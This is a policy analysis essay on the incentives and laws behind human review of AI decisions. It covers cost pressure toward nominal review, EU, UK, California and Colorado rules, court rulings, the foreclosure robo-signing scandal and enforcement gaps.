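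Checking costs money, and Trout finds that insurers generally make much more effort to reduce losses at large companies than at small ones. An insurer can't justify a $10,000 audit of a business that pays $5,000 a year for its policy. So insurers are least likely to check small companies, which also have the weakest reason to review because their assets are limited. Cyber insurers have partly solved this problem with automated scans that take minutes, and software could similarly search a deployer's logs for reviewers who approve a case every two seconds.

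Competition among insurers can undermine all of this. An insurer that demands planted-error tests asks for more work than one that sends a short form, and a customer that wants cheap cover can switch, as New York drivers could switch to a more lenient garage. Insurance Journal quotes a lawyer who thinks market pressure will also make some insurers hesitate to use broad exclusions. A lenient insurer, unlike a lenient garage, eventually pays claims for problems it failed to check for. But it collects premiums for years before the worst claims arrive, and meanwhile it can take customers from stricter insurers.

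## Whether laws that require human review hold under cost pressure

A law can impose the same duty on every company in a market, whereas a strict insurer can lose customers to a lenient one. In the claims example, careful companies lost business because skipping review cut a rival's costs from $20.00 to $18.40 per case. If the law required every company to review, none could win business by dropping its reviewers, and the price would settle near $20.00. Customers would pay about $1.60 more per case, and the people harmed by errors would lose $7.20 less.

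This works only if breaking the law costs a company more than it saves:

chance of detection × penalty per unreviewed case > $1.60

If regulators detect one unreviewed case in 1,000, the penalty has to exceed $1,600 per detected case to make skipping review unprofitable. Nominal review saves slightly less, $1.30 per case, but is harder to detect. If regulators detect one such case in 10,000, the penalty has to exceed $13,000.

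Over a year, the company saves $160,000 by skipping review of 100,000 cases. If it has a 5% chance of getting caught each year, only a fine above $3.2 million would deter it, and its yearly revenue is about $2 million. As with damages claims, threatening a company with more than it owns adds nothing. For small companies, then, regulators usually need to check more often rather than fine more heavily. (Many managers also obey the law without doing this sum, because they don't want to break it.)

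### What the main laws require

| Law | Decisions covered | Human involvement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Listed high-risk uses | Oversight by trained people with authority and support | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | Significant decisions made solely by machine | Usually on request | May 2018 |
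| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | On request | February 2026 |
| California privacy rules | Significant decisions without human involvement | An opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions | January 2027 |
| California Senate Bill 1120 | Health insurers' refusals on medical grounds | A doctor or other qualified clinician decides | January 2025 |
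| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Decisions that AI materially influences | On request after a bad outcome, if commercially reasonable | January 2027 |

The AI Act imposes the broadest duties. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the systems. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article generally requires a person to check each decision. The high-risk list includes hiring, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance, but not ordinary insurance claims.

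These duties were supposed to start applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards for companies weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026. Until the duties take effect, a European employer that uses AI to reject applicants has to rely on older law to know how much human review it owes them.

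Most of that older law is in Article 22 of the data protection regulation. It gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based "solely" on automated processing. A company can automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents or if another law allows it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Britain had the same rule until its 2025 Act, which lets companies automate most significant decisions without meeting any of those conditions, as long as they tell people and offer human intervention afterwards. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

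California's health law is stricter because a clinician has to be involved before the refusal. The clinician must consider the patient's medical history and circumstances, and the recommendation of the patient's doctor. An insurer that had doctors sign refusals in batches, as ProPublica reported of Cigna, would plainly break this law if the law applied to those refusals. But the law sets no minimum review time, and a doctor who opens each file for 20 seconds may be hard to tell apart from one who reads it.

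Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it that May, before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, gives people a right to "meaningful human review" after AI has materially influenced a decision that went against them. The reviewer must be trained, look at the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the AI's output, have authority to change the decision, and not "default to the system output". The law leaves out much of the work where wrongful refusals could do most harm. Many insurers automatically count as compliant because a separate state law already covers their algorithms, and most healthcare organisations are exempt except when they act as employers.

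American bank supervisors have mostly regulated models rather than individual decisions. Under Federal Reserve guidance from 2011, banks should have informed people challenge their models, and those people should have the right incentives and enough influence to get changes made. This is close to real oversight, but a bank can meet the standard without anyone reading a loan application. Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, says that newer guidance known as SR 26-2 leaves out generative and agentic AI, the kinds that banks are now adopting fastest in customer service and software.

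### How wording rewards nominal review

Companies can cheaply avoid a rule that covers only decisions made "solely" by machine. Suppose a lender automates its refusals, 5% of applicants ask for a human to intervene, and each request costs $30 to handle, for an average of $1.50 per application. If the lender instead pays an employee 50 cents per case to click "confirm", it can claim that a person made the decision and that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply. Applicants are then worse off than under open automation, because they lose the right to a proper appeal.

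Courts have made it harder for companies to rely on a token human reviewer. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, a German woman had been refused a loan after a credit agency gave her a poor score. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Having a bank employee at the end of the process therefore isn't enough if the bank rarely departs from the score in practice. The same year, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber had dismissed some drivers by automated decision, because its staff had played little more than a symbolic part.

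California's definition includes a similar idea. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. The rules don't apply to a company that meets this test. This gives companies a reason to carry out real review, but also a reason to fake it convincingly, and they initially judge for themselves whether their reviewers pass. An earlier draft would also have covered tools that substantially facilitate a human decision, which would have left companies less to gain from pretending.

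Colorado took the broader approach. Its law can apply even when a person made the final decision, so a company gains little by adding a reviewer who just clicks to approve, and it may gain little from a careful one. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) says in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that regulators would presume material influence whenever a reviewer saw the AI's output and reached the same result. A careful reviewer who agrees with an accurate system would trigger that presumption almost every time. The company could rebut it by showing that the reviewer had independently examined substantial information, but Crenshaw thinks the presumption still weakens the incentive to review at all, which is a reasonable concern. A state that wants companies to check AI output before acting on it should give some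 benefit to those that can prove they did.

Review on request also catches few errors. Suppose that all 2,000 errors in the claims example hurt the claimant, and that one in 20 of the affected claimants asks for a review, the appeal rate Cigna expected. Reviewers would then see 100 of the errors. If they catch 60% of the errors they see, they would fix 60, compared with 1,200 if they checked every case.

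The phrase "commercially reasonable" could weaken even that right. Colorado's 2024 law had called for human review on appeal where it was "technically feasible", a test almost any company could meet. The new test takes cost into account, so a price war that cut a company's margins might also reduce its legal duty. The Colorado Attorney General (2026) tried to limit this in rules proposed in August. A company would have to prove that review was unreasonable, using specific evidence on factors such as cost, its size and the harm to the customer. The listed factors don't include what rivals do. Where a decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need, such as housing, the rules would presume that review is reasonable.

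The same proposal would make nominal review easier to detect. Companies would have to record who the reviewer was, when the review happened, what evidence was available and why the reviewer upheld or changed the decision. The reasons would have to concern the evidence in the individual case, not the software's general logic. In an afternoon, a regulator with these records could find reviews that lasted a second or two. But in one of the proposal's examples, a shop's reviewer checks a refused credit card application by confirming that the software worked and that the applicant's score was below the cut-off, and may then stop. That seems hard to reconcile with a statute that requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence.

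These laws regulate who the reviewer is and what the reviewer does, probably because a regulator can check a training certificate more easily than the share of errors a reviewer catches. None of them requires a company to measure that share.

### Foreclosure papers signed in bulk

American banks have already faced a sharp rise in work that the law required a human to check. In many states, a bank that wants to take a borrower's home has to go to court. It usually files an affidavit in which an employee swears, from personal knowledge, that the records show what the borrower owes. After house prices collapsed in the late 2000s, the companies that collected mortgage payments had to produce enormous numbers of these affidavits.

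Jeffrey Stephan, who led a document team at GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed as many as 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. At 176 working hours a month, that is about one a minute. He checked little beyond some of the sums owed, and he signed without a notary present, contrary to what was written in the papers. If a proper check took 20 minutes, GMAC would have needed about 19 people to do his work.

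The practice became widely known because Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer who volunteered to defend a homeowner in Maine, questioned Stephan under oath in June 2010. That September, GMAC halted evictions in 23 states, and other large banks soon paused foreclosures too. Federal regulators then examined 14 mortgage companies and found serious weaknesses in how they prepared documents. A Florida court had sanctioned GMAC over its affidavits in 2006, and the Maine judge remarked that the company had carried on regardless.

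The eventual penalties were large. In 2012, five of the biggest mortgage companies, including GMAC's parent, settled with the federal government and 49 states for what officials valued at $25 billion. Only about $5 billion was cash, and most of the rest was relief for borrowers, such as reductions in what they owed. The settlement covered other abuses as well as bad signatures. Borrowers who had lost their homes and filed valid claims received about $1,500 each. Lorraine Brown, who ran the document company DocX, went to prison for five years over a scheme that produced more than a million falsely signed papers.

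In hindsight, the billions of dollars in penalties must have been many times what the companies saved by cutting a few minutes of clerical time per document. But the savings were immediate, and nobody at these companies could have foreseen a penalty of that size from the 2006 sanction. A large fine does little to keep reviewers reading documents if it comes only once, years later, after a volunteer happens to ask the right question.

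The case also shows that a rule can fail across an industry even when it applies to every company. Several companies let the required check become a formality, so the rule did not protect any company from being undercut. The main cause seems to have been the volume of work rather than competition from cheaper rivals. The companies mostly earned a fixed share of each loan, so they had to pay for extra staff themselves, and the owners of the loans wanted foreclosures done quickly. Competition may have helped keep that share low, but there is no good evidence that any company stopped checking because it was losing business.

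In the files that federal regulators sampled, the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, which suggests that many of the unread affidavits would have passed a check. This supports the view that required review often catches little. But the regulators also found some foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower was in bankruptcy or had legal protection as a member of the armed forces. Losing a home is serious enough to justify a 20-minute check even when few cases are wrong. If the check costs $10 and catches 60% of errors, and a wrongful foreclosure costs $50,000, the check pays for itself once about one case in 3,000 is wrong.

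The 2012 settlement included a better remedy than the affidavit, because it tested whether the work was right, not only whether somebody had signed it. An independent monitor checked samples of the companies' work against set error thresholds, and companies that kept failing faced penalties.

### Enforcement so far

Regulators have rarely penalised companies whose human review of AI decisions was only nominal, though some have acted on related failures. In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain properly, when customers asked, why software had refused them credit cards despite their good credit. That failure is much easier to prove than a reviewer's failure to think about a decision.

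New York City's bias audit law shows how hard it can be to enforce a law that lets companies decide whether they are covered. Since 2023 it has required employers to publish an annual bias audit of certain hiring software, but only if the software substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. Nobody outside the companies could tell whether the rest had broken the law, did not use such software, or had decided that their recruiters had enough discretion for the law not to apply. The state comptroller reported in 2025 that the city had received only two complaints in two years. City staff had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible ones. The law concerns audits rather than human review, but a review law that let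 companies decide whether they were covered would probably be hard to enforce too.

Colorado's penalties look large enough to deter companies from refusing human review, but limits on enforcement weaken them. GLACIS (2026), a guide from a company that sells compliance tools, puts the maximum at $20,000 per violation. If a proper review costs $50, refusing one would lose the company money on average if the chance of the full penalty were above one in 400. But only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 a company normally gets 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before the state can sue. A company that breaks the law unknowingly and fixes the violation after the first warning therefore pays no penalty and keeps whatever it saved before then.

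The attorney general can skip the warning if a violation was knowing or repeated. That exception covers a company that openly refuses reviews, but companies whose reviews are only nominal often violate the law unknowingly, or at least appear to. Crenshaw quotes the attorney general's office as planning to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The legislature gave the office $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the law would require 0.4 of an additional full-time position, or about 800 hours of work a year. If an investigation takes 40 hours, the money covers 20 investigations a year across all the employers, landlords and lenders in the state. The office can use other staff, but it would have to take them off other cases.

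The AI Act's fines have a different gap, which is that they can be too low to deter small companies. A deployer that neglects its oversight duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. Suppose a firm that sorts job applications has the same costs as the claims company and yearly revenue of about $2 million. Its maximum fine would be about $60,000, while skipping review would save it $160,000 a year, so it would come out ahead even if it were fined every year. A regulator could also order the firm to stop using the system, which would probably deter it more.

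### Useless review and small companies

Opponents of these laws argue that they will still require review after it has stopped being useful. In the claims example, a law that still required review after errors had fallen to 0.5% would waste $160,000 a year at one company. Legislatures revise laws slowly, while AI systems improve every few months. The objection is stronger if Green is right that a required reviewer can make a flawed system look safe.

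SIFMA represents American investment banks, brokers and asset managers. In its *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), it asks Colorado to let companies refuse human review of high-volume decisions, such as credit card refusals, if they tell applicants which criteria led to the refusal. This is sensible where the criteria are simple and the data are right, because a person who rechecks that a credit score of 580 is below a minimum of 620 adds nothing. But high volume doesn't make errors rarer, and a faulty rule does more harm when applied to a million applicants than to a hundred. SIFMA's argument against review is stronger for simple sums than for predictions about people.

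Some rules may also block improvements to review. Colorado's August proposal would forbid automated decision-making technology from assisting in a meaningful human review, presumably to stop automated systems from being used to approve each other's output. But in the test on default judgments, reviewers with an AI assistant were faster and more accurate than those without one. A ban would keep review expensive, which gives companies another reason to argue that it isn't commercially reasonable.

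Small companies have more reason than large ones to complain about the cost of compliance, because part of it is the same however many cases they handle. Suppose training, record-keeping and a system for handling requests cost $50,000 a year. That adds 50 cents per case for a company with 100,000 cases a year and $10 for one with 5,000. The smaller company could be just as careful and still go out of business. Crenshaw also complains that Colorado published no estimate of compliance costs, and asks for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear.

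Exempting small companies solves that problem but brings back the original one, because an exempt company can undercut a covered one by $1.60 per case. Liability also deters exempt companies least. California's rules generally don't apply to companies with less than about $28 million in yearly revenue, unless they handle or trade in a lot of personal data. Colorado covers companies of every size but lets smaller ones argue that they can't afford a particular review. This is probably the better compromise, though a small landlord would have to produce the evidence without the lawyers a large one could rely on.

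On the other side, campaigners think the rules are already too weak. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objects that many likely users of these systems are exempt and that people whose rights are violated can't sue under the law. In October, EPIC told the state that deployers could use parts of the draft rules to evade responsibility. If evasion is easy, a company that pays for real review is at a competitive disadvantage against one that uses lawyers to avoid it.

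Both sides could accept a law based on results, which would let a company reduce human review once independent tests, using planted errors and cases with known answers, showed that its remaining errors were rare enough. This would protect careful companies from being undercut and allow useless review to end. The law would have to stop companies from choosing testers for their leniency, or testers would become lenient to win business, as New York's emissions garages did.

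### Pressure between jurisdictions

States compete for business, so a state may hesitate to require review that its neighbours don't. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many people in the technology industry feared the 2024 law would make companies avoid Colorado. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* describes other pressure on the original law: a federal lawsuit against it, an executive order from the Trump administration challenging state AI laws, and the state attorney general's promise not to enforce the law while its replacement was pending. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted in May that the lawsuit, by Elon Musk's company xAI, could delay the new law as well.

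The replacement law clearly requires less of companies. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) says it drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says companies no longer have to assess their systems' impact. But the legislature kept the right to human review and defined it in more detail than before. If Colorado had only wanted to attract technology companies, it could have removed that right altogether.

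Europe's delay has a similar mix of motives. *EU AI Act implementation*, from the European research project ALFIE, links the changes, which include simpler duties for smaller organisations, to a debate about balancing public protection with business competitiveness. The missing standards were also an obstacle, since companies would have had to comply without knowing how regulators would judge them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the delay only gives Brussels more time. On that view, the pressure has hardly changed the law, though the delay will still matter to a company deciding how many reviewers to hire for 2027.

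Most deployers would gain little by moving away. Colorado's law protects its residents and people seeking opportunities there, even when a company doing business in the state has its office elsewhere. The AI Act similarly covers companies outside the EU if they use a system's output inside it. A lender could escape these rules only by giving up its customers in Colorado or the EU, which would cost far more than $1.60 per case. Threats to leave are therefore less credible from companies that sell to the public than from developers choosing where to put a laboratory. The pressure is more serious when business groups can persuade a national government to override every state at once, because the rules can then disappear without any employer leaving a state.
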